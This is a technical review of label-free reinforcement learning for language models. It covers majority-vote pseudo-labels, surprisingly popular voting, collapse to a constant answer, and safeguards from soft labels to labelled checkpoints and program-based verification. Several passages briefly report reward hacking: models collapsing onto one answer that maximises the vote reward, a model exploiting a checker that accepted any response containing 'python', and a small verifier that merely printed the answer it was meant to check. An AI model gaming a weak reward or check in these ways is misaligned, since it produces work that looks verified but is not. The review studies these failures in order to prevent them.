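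Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models can agree even when a question has no right answer. They showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for how often each model chooses each letter, so a shared tendency to choose A can't explain the result. The models must have been reacting to the strings in similar ways.

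### Popular misconceptions and surprisingly popular answers

A language model trained on what people write may learn common errors, such as the belief that Pennsylvania's capital is Philadelphia rather than Harrisburg. A majority vote then reinforces them. The errors may also have a common cause. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that when models chose wrongly, they tended to choose options with more Wikipedia page views. A bias towards famous names would skew answers in the same direction on many questions, so a larger batch wouldn't cancel it out.

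In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a voting method for this situation. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than people predicted. In an example that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital. 80 per cent say "yes" and predict that 95 per cent will agree. The other 20 per cent correctly say "no" but realise that the mistake is common, so they predict 80 per cent "yes" votes. The average prediction is 92 per cent "yes" and 8 per cent "no". "No" wins because it gets 20 per cent of the votes, more than the predicted 8 per cent.

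The method works because people's predictions of the vote allow for both possible answers, while the actual vote depends on which one is true. Suppose everyone would vote "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 80 per cent vote "yes" even though it isn't. Anyone unsure of the truth predicts something between 80 and 100 per cent, so the average prediction is above the actual 80. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that the method provably finds the right answer in the limit of a large crowd, even if most people are wrong. The proof assumes that respondents are honest and share a common prior, and that some of them have evidence for the truth.

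An earlier scheme by Prelec, the Bayesian Truth Serum, turns the idea into a score that can serve as a reward. Let $\bar x(a)$ be the share of rollouts with answer *a*, $y_i$ the distribution of answers that rollout *i* predicts, and $\bar y(a)$ the geometric mean of the predictions for *a*. A rollout with answer $a_i$ earns

$$r_i=\log\frac{\bar x(a_i)}{\bar y(a_i)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar x\,\|\,y_i)$$

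The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer, and the second penalises a bad prediction. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" scores −0.28 and "no" scores 1.11, so training would favour the correct minority answer.

But if the model is overconfident, the score favours the wrong answer. If 80 per cent of rollouts are right and every rollout predicts that 95 per cent will give that answer, the right answer scores −0.31 and the wrong one 1.25. If every rollout correctly predicts 80 per cent, both score zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs rollouts with the right answer to make different predictions from the rest. That is plausible for people with different knowledge, but all rollouts come from one model, and there is no obvious reason why a rollout that reaches "Harrisburg" would predict that most others won't.

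Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score as a label-free reward in GRPO to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. They trained SmolLM3-3B on true/false questions that came with a user's opinion, with 64 rollouts per question. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy with an opinion stated rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

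The experiment shows that the score can work as a reward, but it doesn't test misconceptions. Mytsyk and colleagues' theorems concern whether the model reports its own belief, which may be false. A simpler score that uses no predictions and rewards rare answers more had a similar effect, so surprise relative to the predictions may not be essential. In two of their other runs, including one without the penalty for bad predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything.

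Choosing surprisingly popular answers without further training has had mixed results. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the idea to the probabilities that language models assign to texts. With GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, this raised accuracy by up to 24 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu), four newer models judged 871 code-review items. Surprisingly popular voting and the other variants tested were about one point less accurate than a plain majority vote, and a smaller test that included TruthfulQA showed the same pattern.

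Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent benefit either. On 100 yes/no questions about facts, the method's accuracy was within about two points of a majority vote for each of five models. On 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 per cent of the time. This result is weak evidence about the method, because the exam's makers had selected questions that leading models got wrong. The five models answered only 10 to 28 per cent of the 35 questions correctly, so reversing almost any of their choices would have scored well.

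### Essays and advice

An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer to count. A method can group responses by meaning instead, but someone or something has to decide which responses mean the same thing. Even then, two essays that repeat the same false claim would count as agreeing.

Using several language models as judges avoids the matching problem but not the shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. For *n* equally reliable judges with error correlation *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

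$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Because their errors are correlated, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 4.8. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

### Why the starting model matters

He and colleagues propose using the onset of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from gold rewards. They count the majority-voting steps before reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent, which came to 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 for their seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Higher counts went with larger gains on AIME 2024 from one pass through DAPO with gold rewards. The count predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and obtaining it took less than a fifth of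 the tokens used in the gold-reward runs.

The evidence for this measure is thin. Three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted more than 100, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues say the measure needs no true answers, but reward accuracy is defined by comparison with gold rewards. They also describe it as robust on multiple-choice questions, but a model that always picked the same one of four letters would keep a reward accuracy of about 25 per cent and never count as collapsed.

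In the comparison of model families, the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40. The instruction-tuned version lasted longer but also collapsed, while some Qwen models stayed stable. Larger size did not protect against collapse in either family. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps.

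*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives good evidence that the difference between model families comes from training, although He et al. call it architectural. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on solutions to 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution. Majority voting clearly improved the model fine-tuned on full reasoning, but not the one fine-tuned on final solutions alone, even though both had trained on the extra mathematical text. It didn't improve the standard instruction-tuned Llama either.

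The researchers attribute the difference to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers. When they trained models on only eight problems with gold rewards, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1 per cent of its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. By then, Llama had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 and Qwen 29.7. Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but its reasoning supported its correct answers less often, as judged by a language model. Llama was apparently memorising answers to the eight problems without learning much that helped on others.

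Fine-tuning on full reasoning made Llama's reasoning support its answers more often, which fits this explanation. But the fine-tuning also taught the model to write long solutions and exposed it to many new methods, and either could have helped on its own. Qwen's advantage may partly have another cause, since Qwen models also improve with spurious rewards.

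## Safeguards that need no new information

Classical self-training has several safeguards against wrong pseudo-labels: confidence thresholds, balanced classes, soft labels, slowly changing teachers, penalties for moving too far and a gradual increase in difficulty. They use only the model, its prompts and its outputs, so label-free reinforcement learning could in principle adopt them all.

Safeguards must protect against both confident errors on individual problems and collapse, in which the model gives the same answer to every problem. A safeguard prevents collapse only if it stops that answer from earning the highest possible reward. Otherwise it can delay collapse, but longer training may still cause it.

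### Confidence thresholds

In 2020 Sohn and colleagues introduced FixMatch, which trains an image classifier on its own predictions when they pass a confidence threshold. The network predicts the class of a lightly altered unlabelled image. If it gives that class a probability of at least 95 per cent, it learns to predict the same class for a heavily altered copy. With only 250 labelled images, FixMatch reached 94.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The labelled images stayed in training throughout, which helped keep the network's confidence tied to the real classes.

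For a language model, the closest equivalent of the threshold is a minimum vote share. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on DAPO were right more often when more rollouts agreed, so a threshold removes wrong labels.

Training on the easiest third of DAPO kept the runs of Shafayat and colleagues stable, and those problems can be selected using the vote shares of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without any true answers. The runs covered about 17,400 prompts, roughly twice as many as the model had seen when its accuracy began to fall on the full set. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on the same problems, although they were selected using the smaller model's votes. But a model that gave the same answer to every problem would still earn full reward on them.

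Filtering by vote share can have little effect on accuracy. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six benchmarks from 42.2 to 42.8 per cent. Thresholds therefore carry over only partly from self-training to reinforcement learning without labels, mainly as a way to delay collapse. They can't filter out a wrong answer that wins a large share of the votes.

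### Soft labels and small updates

A soft label keeps the classifier's probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one class and 30 for the other, while a hard label keeps only the winner. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, compared them for a simple classifier and two bell-shaped clusters, with fresh unlabelled data in every round. Confident, fairly hard labels worked best over a few rounds. Over many rounds, soft labels and very small updates worked better. (These predictions come from a technique in statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous but is usually accurate.)

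A simplified case shows how small updates can help. Let the classifier's weights be *w*, and let each round choose new weights *u* that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u\cdot x-w\cdot x)^2\bigr]+\lambda\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

In each round, the second term multiplies the weight in each main direction of the data by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where *s* is the average squared value of the inputs in that direction; without this term, the new classifier would copy the old one exactly. Suppose *s* is 2 along the line through the two cluster centres and 1 in all other directions, and *λ* is 0.01. After 500 rounds, the useful part of the weights, which lies along that line, has shrunk to 8.3 per cent of its original size and the rest to 0.7 per cent. A classifier that started 45 degrees off is now less than 5 degrees off.

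The classifier turns towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, which helps only if the classes differ in that direction. This condition is the cluster assumption again, and it has no clear equivalent for mathematics problems. GRPO already makes small updates, but any benefit from them must come from something else, such as errors that cancel across prompts.

Takahashi also warns that self-training does much worse than supervised training when one class is far more common than the other. The weights and the bias, a constant that favours one class regardless of the input, then drift out of proportion to each other. Fixing the bias at its initial value and moving gradually from soft to hard labels brings accuracy close to that of supervised training.

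RESTRAIN applies soft labels to majority voting. It treats each answer in turn as the pseudo-label, computes a GRPO update for it, and averages the updates with weights that rise with vote share. In the earlier example, 290 got four votes, the correct answer, 300, got three, and 4,788 got one. If the weights are proportional to the votes, the advantages are +0.16, −0.06 and −0.46, compared with +1, −1 and −1 under a plain majority vote. 290 still gains, but much more slowly, and 300 loses very little.

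Giving every answer the same weight would be worse. The advantages would be −0.05, −0.03 and +0.29, with the rarest answer gaining the most. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when few rollouts earn a reward. It may explain why training collapsed even sooner when Yu and colleagues tried equal weights.

RESTRAIN has two more rules. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, every rollout for that prompt receives an advantage of −1. Each prompt also has a fixed weight that rises with the untrained model's vote share. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems gave these average accuracies on six benchmarks, in per cent:

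| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 |
| RESTRAIN with hard majority labels | 37.5 |
| RESTRAIN without the penalty for low agreement | 42.1 |
| RESTRAIN without prompt weights | 47.7 |
| Gold rewards | 51.4 |

The near-tie with gold rewards depends on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9 per cent and gold rewards 73.7. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the averages were 46.1 for RESTRAIN, 49.0 for gold rewards and 40.0 for TTRL. Prompt weights did not help in mathematics, where the average without them was 46.3.

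When Yu and colleagues ignored prompts with low agreement, as a threshold would, instead of penalizing every answer on them, the result was about the same as without the rule, so the benefit came from the penalty. An arbitrary answer can win the vote on these prompts. In the small model of a spreading answer, when 16 rollouts vote on a hard problem, no answer would get three votes about half the time, and the penalty would then push against the answer 1 as well.

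The benefit of soft labels therefore partly carries over to reinforcement learning. They slow the reinforcement of wrong answers, and RESTRAIN remained stable in a run where TTRL collapsed after 50 steps. But RESTRAIN assumes that errors occur where agreement is low. If a wrong answer gets 14 of 16 votes, it receives most of the weight, and its prompt counts for more than a prompt with less agreement.

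### Class balance with open answers

Arazo and colleagues used a penalty to keep a model from predicting the same class for every input. The penalty requires knowing how common each class is, so it can't be applied directly to open answers. It does work for multiple-choice questions if the trainer shuffles the options at random, because each position is then correct equally often.

For open answers, a substitute could build on Takahashi's fixed bias, since a tendency to answer 1 whatever the question acts like a bias term. A trainer could record how often each answer wins the vote before training, and later subtract a penalty *κ* from the reward for any answer that wins more often across prompts than it did then. In the small model, a hard problem on which 1 wins would then raise the shared parameter by $(1-\kappa)\,p\,(1-p)$ instead of $p\,(1-p)$. A penalty as large as the reward would stop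 that increase, and a constant answer would no longer earn the highest reward.

This would also discourage correct answers on problems whose answer is 1, and the initial frequencies would include the untrained model's mistakes. The model might also learn many stock answers, each too rare to be penalized heavily. Class balance can therefore help prevent collapse, but not a confident error on a single problem, because one error hardly changes the overall frequencies.

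### Weighting votes and pairs

A method can change how it counts the votes instead of how the winning answer affects training. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCOPE, which gives more weight to confident responses. To measure confidence, SCOPE averages how concentrated the model's next-token predictions are, first within each reasoning step and then across steps. An answer with two votes can then beat one with three if its responses are more than 1.5 times as confident. An answer with 20 per cent of the votes would need responses more than four times as confident to beat one with 80 per cent.

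SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label, chosen by a vote among rollouts drawn at random from the whole pool. If two answers are nearly tied, different subgroups may get different labels, which has much the same effect as a soft label. If one answer leads clearly, every subgroup gets that answer.

Across four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, SCOPE's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than TTRL's. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 30.7 per cent of its pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 25.4 per cent of TTRL's. Most of this gain came from the confidence weights, since it remained when SCOPE used a single group. But with the weights alone, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 16.7 per cent, barely above the 16.5 per cent it reached with TTRL. With subgroups alone it was 20.4 per cent, and with both it was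 22.5 per cent. More varied labels apparently helped more than more accurate ones, although a difference of four points on AIME 2024 is little more than one problem.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes PC-Dr.DPO, which deals only with votes that depend on an unlucky sample. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair, in this case the one with the winning answer. When the vote share is low, PC-Dr.DPO gives more weight to pairs in which the model already prefers that response, which limits the size of the update. For example, if the model gives the preferred ranking a probability of 80 per cent for one pair and 40 per cent for another, reducing the vote share from 100 to 25 per cent lowers the limit by about a quarter.

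PC-Dr.DPO also stores the responses to a problem the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the method trains on the stored responses instead. This preserves the unanimous answer whether it is right or wrong. Without the store, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 fell from 58.4 to 56.3 per cent.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of those 24, both on AIME 2025, every method collapsed. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed under TTRL but improved from 43.5 to 45.8 per cent under PC-Dr.DPO, in a run of about 3,400 steps. This is good evidence of stability, but the method also replaces GRPO with DPO, so the reweighting may not be what kept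 training stable.

### Slow teachers and frozen labels

The slowly changing teacher in *Co-rewarding* had a forerunner in Mean Teacher, which Tarvainen and Valpola introduced for image classifiers in 2017. After each step, the teacher's parameters $\theta_T$ move slightly towards the student's parameters *θ*:

$$\theta_T\;\leftarrow\;\alpha\,\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

If *α* is 0.99, more than 95 per cent of a lasting change in the student reaches the teacher within 300 steps, so the teacher can't keep lasting errors out.

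*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran the *Co-rewarding* method for two passes over 14,000 DAPO problems, and the teacher helped much less than in the original experiments. The method's average accuracy was 0.6 points above TTRL's with Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.2 points below with Qwen3-8B-Base. TTRL scored well above the untrained models in these runs, so the teacher had little damage to prevent. Averaged teachers also delay collapse in reinforcement learning without labels, but they don't prevent it, because a constant answer earns full reward once the teacher gives it too.

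Fixing the labels with a single vote before training removes the incentive to give every problem the same answer, because a model that always answers 1 earns the reward only on problems whose label is 1. But a model earns the highest reward by reproducing every label, including the wrong ones, so fixed labels still reinforce confident errors. They also did little for accuracy in experiments by Yu and colleagues. Compared with TTRL, they raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 0.9 points on DAPO and lowered it by 0.4 points on a set of 5,000 synthetic problems.

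### Staying close to the base model

The penalty for moving away from the base model was too weak to stop a constant answer in the runs that collapsed, but a stronger one might. In the earlier example, always answering 1 required a divergence of 6.9. Always giving the problem's leading answer requires only log 2, or about 0.7, if that answer starts with a probability of one half. Either change raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1. If the penalty is *β* times the divergence, this gain exceeds the penalty for the leading answer when *β* is below about 0.7, but exceeds the penalty for the constant answer only when *β* is below about 0.07. Any value in between lets the model settle on its leading answer but makes a constant answer worse than no training.

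Shafayat et al. and He et al. used coefficients far below this range. But the calculation is optimistic. Changes in wording and reasoning also add to the divergence, so a strong penalty would slow useful learning too. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward when a group is almost unanimous.

At its usual strength, the penalty therefore only delays collapse. A much stronger penalty might prevent collapse, but it would still favour a wrong answer that the base model gives most often over a correct one that it gives less often.

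### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied classifiers for data that change over time, such as yearbook portraits. A classifier trained on the oldest portraits may do badly on the newest, but it can label slightly newer ones, learn from those labels, and repeat the process on later portraits. The researchers proved a limit on the final error in cases where going straight to the newest data could fail completely. Takahashi notes that their theory assumes unlimited unlabelled data at each stage and an initial classifier close to the best possible.

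Small steps are harder to define in mathematics than in portraits, because a slightly harder problem may need a method the model has never used, while a slightly newer portrait looks much like an older one. Training stayed stable on the easiest third of DAPO, but that experiment didn't go on to harder problems.

DiagEvo, a method from Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, adjusts the difficulty as the model improves. (This isn't the Wei of the expansion theorem.) One model writes questions, and another, the solver, trains on its own majority answers to them. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the vote shares of the two leading answers. A question stays in training only if

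$$p_{\mathrm{low}}\le p_1\le p_{\mathrm{high}}\quad\text{and}\quad p_1\ge\tau\,p_2$$

The first condition excludes questions that are too hard or too easy. The second excludes near-ties, in which another sample might produce a different label. So the filter guards against unlucky votes, but a wrong answer passes if it has a clear lead and a vote share in the permitted range.

DiagEvo raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base on nine benchmarks from 50.0 to 57.4 per cent, while R-Zero, an earlier method of the same kind, reached 53.8. DiagEvo uses a separate instruction-tuned model, with 4 billion parameters by default, to find the causes of the solver's mistakes and guide new questions towards them, so the gain depends partly on information from outside the solver. It also marks a weakness as "mastered" once the solver's answers to questions about it mostly agree, which means that a consistent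 misconception would count as mastered.

Raising the difficulty of problems gradually is a safeguard that partly carries over from self-training to reinforcement learning. It gives the model more reliable labels at the start, but errors from one stage can pass to the next, and the votes don't show these errors.

### A second vote after unlearning

Du and colleagues try to find wrong majorities directly. Their method, DCRL, takes 16 rollouts from the model, then trains a temporary copy for one step to make the tokens in those rollouts less likely, especially those the model was most confident in. The copy produces 16 more rollouts. The pseudo-label is the answer with the largest harmonic mean of its vote shares in the two sets, the same rule that Self-Harmony applies to rewordings. The original majority answer still gets a reward of 0.5 if it isn't chosen.

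Suppose this unlearning step reduces the share of 290 from 60 to 6 per cent and that of 300 from 30 to 20 per cent. The answer 300 then wins, because the harmonic mean of its two shares is 0.24, against 0.11 for 290. Du and colleagues prove that their rule finds the correct answer if unlearning weakens the wrong majority much more than it weakens the correct answer. The result depends on that assumption, because if 290 had been correct, the rule would have replaced a right label with a wrong one given the same vote shares.

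The second vote improved results only slightly in the experiments. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.3 per cent on five benchmarks with the full method and 56.0 when a plain majority vote chose the labels. Du and colleagues acknowledge that both votes can favour the same wrong answer.

The next table compares the four methods' average accuracies, in per cent. The benchmarks differ between rows.

| Method and model | Untrained | TTRL | New method | Gold rewards |
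|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRAIN, Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| DCRL, Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 47.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 | – |
| PC-Dr.DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 47.1 | 46.6 | – |

RESTRAIN and DCRL both score within half a point of training with gold rewards, but their gold results differ. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 85.0 per cent with gold rewards in the RESTRAIN experiments and 76.8 per cent in the DCRL experiments, although both teams trained it on 14,000 DAPO problems. A weak gold run may therefore explain DCRL's small gap more than the quality of its labels does.

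### Why outputs alone can't expose a confident error

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* states without proof that a wrong population majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. The argument for this is short. Let *D* be everything a method can collect from the model: any number of rollouts, their probabilities, and the outputs of copies that it has prompted or trained differently. *D* depends only on the model, the prompts and the method's own choices. Now take two answer keys that differ on a single problem, with 300 as the answer in one and 290 in the other. *D* has the same distribution under both keys, so the method chooses each answer equally often under both. Therefore

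$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{key with }300)+\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{key with }290)\;\le\;1$$

A method that is right more than half the time under one key must be wrong more than half the time under the other.

The second key is impossible because 17 × 24 − 9 × 12 is 300, but a method can rule it out only by doing the arithmetic or using some other fact about the problem. A calculator could do the arithmetic, but it would be a source of information other than the model. The model's own arithmetic can't settle the matter, since that is what the method is supposed to check.

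A method can avoid the argument by assuming something that makes one of the two keys less plausible. DCRL assumes that unlearning weakens wrong majorities more than right answers. SCOPE assumes that correct reasoning comes with higher confidence, and co-training assumes that two views make independent mistakes. Any of these assumptions may hold for a particular model and subject, but testing them requires some problems with known answers. Training can also make a true assumption false, as it did with the link between self-certainty and correctness.

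The argument is about identifying wrong majorities, but training can sometimes correct them without identifying them, as it did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Correcting them this way requires only that errors across the whole batch don't outweigh the correct signal, which is a weaker condition than being able to tell which votes are wrong.

In practice, even these safeguards have relied on labels. Yu and colleagues compared settings for RESTRAIN by their accuracy on benchmarks with known answers. Accuracy dropped sharply when they doubled the penalty for low agreement or raised its threshold from three votes to five. Du and colleagues compared unlearning rates in the same way, and a rate about three times the best one lowered average accuracy from 56.3 to 50.5 per cent. Someone without labels would have no reliable way to choose these settings.

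## Safeguards that bring in outside information

A method that uses only a model's outputs can't rule out an answer key in which 17 × 24 − 9 × 12 is 290 instead of 300. A correct label for that problem can, and so can a calculator. How much of this outside information a training run needs depends on which failure it is meant to catch. Collapse affects every problem, so labels for a small sample are enough to reveal it. But a confident error may affect only one problem, in which case labels for other problems help little.

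### Labels that decide when to stop

Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of problems with known answers and using it only to test the model and choose the best checkpoint. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best checkpoints from majority voting on MATH and on older AIME problems were about as accurate as the best ones from gold rewards. On the harder DAPO set, the best checkpoint reached 75 per cent of the final performance with gold rewards. Stopping in time kept the early gains, but training with gold rewards went on to produce more.

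The number of labels depends on how small a drop the trainer wants to catch. Suppose accuracy falls from 50 to 45 per cent. The test should detect this 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance, from problem to problem, of the change in score, the number of labelled problems is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{0.05^2}\approx 2{,}470\,\sigma^2$$

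Testing the two checkpoints on different problems, with one answer to each, gives a variance of 0.50 and takes about 1,230 problems per checkpoint. Using the same problems for both reduces the variance to 0.15 if 10 per cent of them go from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, and about 365 problems are then enough. Averaging 32 answers per problem, as Shafayat and colleagues did in their tests, also removes most of the randomness in single answers. If the changes in success rates on individual problems have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 140 problems are enough.

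Testing 20 times during a run raises the chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall chance at 5 per cent roughly doubles these numbers, so it is reasonable to plan for a few hundred labels. A fall from 50 to 20 per cent is much easier to detect and takes only about 30 problems with one answer each.

### Labels for the most misleading votes

Labels can also replace wrong votes during training. In May 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, asked which prompts are most worth labelling. (This isn't the Wang of Self-Harmony or SCOPE.) Their measure, the corrective advantage gap or CAG, compares the advantages *A* that the true answer would give a prompt's rollouts with the advantages $\tilde A$ that the vote gives them:

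$$\mathrm{CAG}=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

If the correct answer is 300, eight rollouts give these values:

| Answers | CAG |
|---|---|
| 300 wins the vote | 0 |
| 290 seven times, 300 once | 5.7 |
| 290 four times, 300 three times, 4,788 once | 5.3 |
| 290 twice, 300 once, five other answers once each | 4.4 |
| 290 four times, four other wrong answers | 2.8 |
| 290 eight times | 0 |

The gap between training with and without true labels is largest when the model usually gives the same wrong answer but sometimes gives the right one. If all eight rollouts give the same answer, such as 290, their rewards equal one another with or without the true label, so the label changes nothing. In GRPO, a true label can therefore correct a confident error only if at least one rollout reaches the right answer.

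Wang and colleagues prove that a larger CAG lowers the upper limit on how closely a prompt's two updates can align. If the gradients of *G* rollouts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the updates is exactly $1-\mathrm{CAG}^2/2G$. For the prompt with four votes for 290 and three for 300, this formula gives −0.77, so the update from the vote points largely opposite to the update from the label.

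A trainer needs the true answer to calculate the CAG, and so can't know the CAG before buying the label. The researchers' practical method, CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers trained on the labels bought so far. Their inputs are the model's internal activations, the split of the vote and the length of the responses. One classifier estimates whether the vote is right, and the other estimates the CAG of doubtful prompts. CARE keeps the votes most likely to be right, buys labels for the doubtful prompts with the highest estimated CAG and drops the rest. For the two larger models, it kept 25 per cent of votes, bought labels for 20 per cent of prompts and dropped 55 per cent.

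All runs made two passes through DAPO. The average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| Prompts with true labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TTRL) | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, highest true CAG (oracle) | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

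Labeling randomly chosen prompts didn't help, and training still collapsed. In a preliminary test, it collapsed even when the whole labeling budget went to randomly chosen prompts whose votes were wrong. The oracle largely prevented collapse, but for the smallest model it scored no higher than TTRL. The study judges each run by its most accurate checkpoint, so a run that later collapses can still do well.

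CARE beat the oracle even though it had to estimate the CAG, so its advantage must have another source. The oracle run trained on all the remaining votes, right or wrong, while CARE dropped most of them. Random selection and the oracle both did better when trained on the labelled prompts alone than when votes on the unlabelled prompts were included. Removing only the wrong votes, without replacing them, also kept training stable, which is good evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse.

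This kind of help requires many labels. Labelling a fifth of DAPO takes about 3,500 labels per pass, roughly ten times as many as early stopping uses, and the second pass may require different ones. On the smallest model, CARE matched gold rewards only when it had labels for 40 per cent of the prompts.

### A verifier trained on 200 answers

Researchers can also use a small set of labels to train a verifier that judges the remaining answers. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (June 2026), Kato, Chu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct solve 200 word problems with known answers. They marked each solution right or wrong and trained a copy of the model to predict the mark. The copy then judged the original model's solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems. They kept the 2,911 solutions that the copy approved with the lowest entropy, and fine-tuned the original model on these and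 the 200 labelled problems.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| The same, plus all 100,000 unchecked solutions | 25.6% |
| The same, plus 34,731 approved solutions | 27.4% |
| The same, plus the 2,911 approved with lowest entropy | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The test set has 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The entropy filter's apparent benefit could be due to chance, and the near-tie with 3,000 labels is imprecise. The figure of 200 labels excludes 500 validation problems with known answers, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training the verifier and the model. In a second experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote programs to answer questions about images, and the gain was smaller, from 52.2 to 54.1 per cent.

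A small labelled set can teach a verifier common signs of a bad solution, but it will miss rare mistakes. If an error affects one problem in 500, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of 200 labelled problems contains it.

Kato and colleagues selected the solutions once and then used ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because it makes responses that the verifier wrongly accepts more common. Egashira and colleagues saw this ruin a model in their experiments when the checker accepted any response containing "python".

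### Checking answers by running a program

Computers can check some answers without labels. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2026, a second language model reads the problem and a rollout, writes a Python program to recompute the answer, and runs it. If the output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts for extra votes, five in the best setting. If four rollouts answered 290 and three answered 300, confirming one of the three would make 300 the winner.

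The majority answer was wrong much more often as the problems got harder, from MATH-500 through AMC to AIME 2024. Yet the checks changed the winning answer on 12.9 per cent of problems in MATH-500, 10.8 per cent in AMC and only 5.4 per cent in AIME. Extra votes can only help an answer that some rollout gave, and on hard problems there is often no rollout with the right answer. The checking programs are probably also harder to write for these problems.

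With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the method was more accurate than TTRL on MATH-500 (74.6 per cent against 73.0), AMC (50.9 against 48.9) and AIME (20.8 against 15.8). The AIME gain is the largest but amounts to only one and a half problems. Accuracy on AIME reached 18.3 per cent when the second model judged rollouts without running any code, so about half of the gain there came from that model's judgement alone.

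Passing the check was fairly weak evidence that a rollout was right. Only 39 per cent of the rollouts that passed were right for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 38 per cent for Qwen3-4B. That is about twice the share among all rollouts, which is enough to improve a vote but not to replace it. Giving confirmed rollouts extra votes therefore worked better than discarding all the unconfirmed ones. A verifier with only half a billion parameters made training worse, because it often wrote a program that just printed the rollout's answer.

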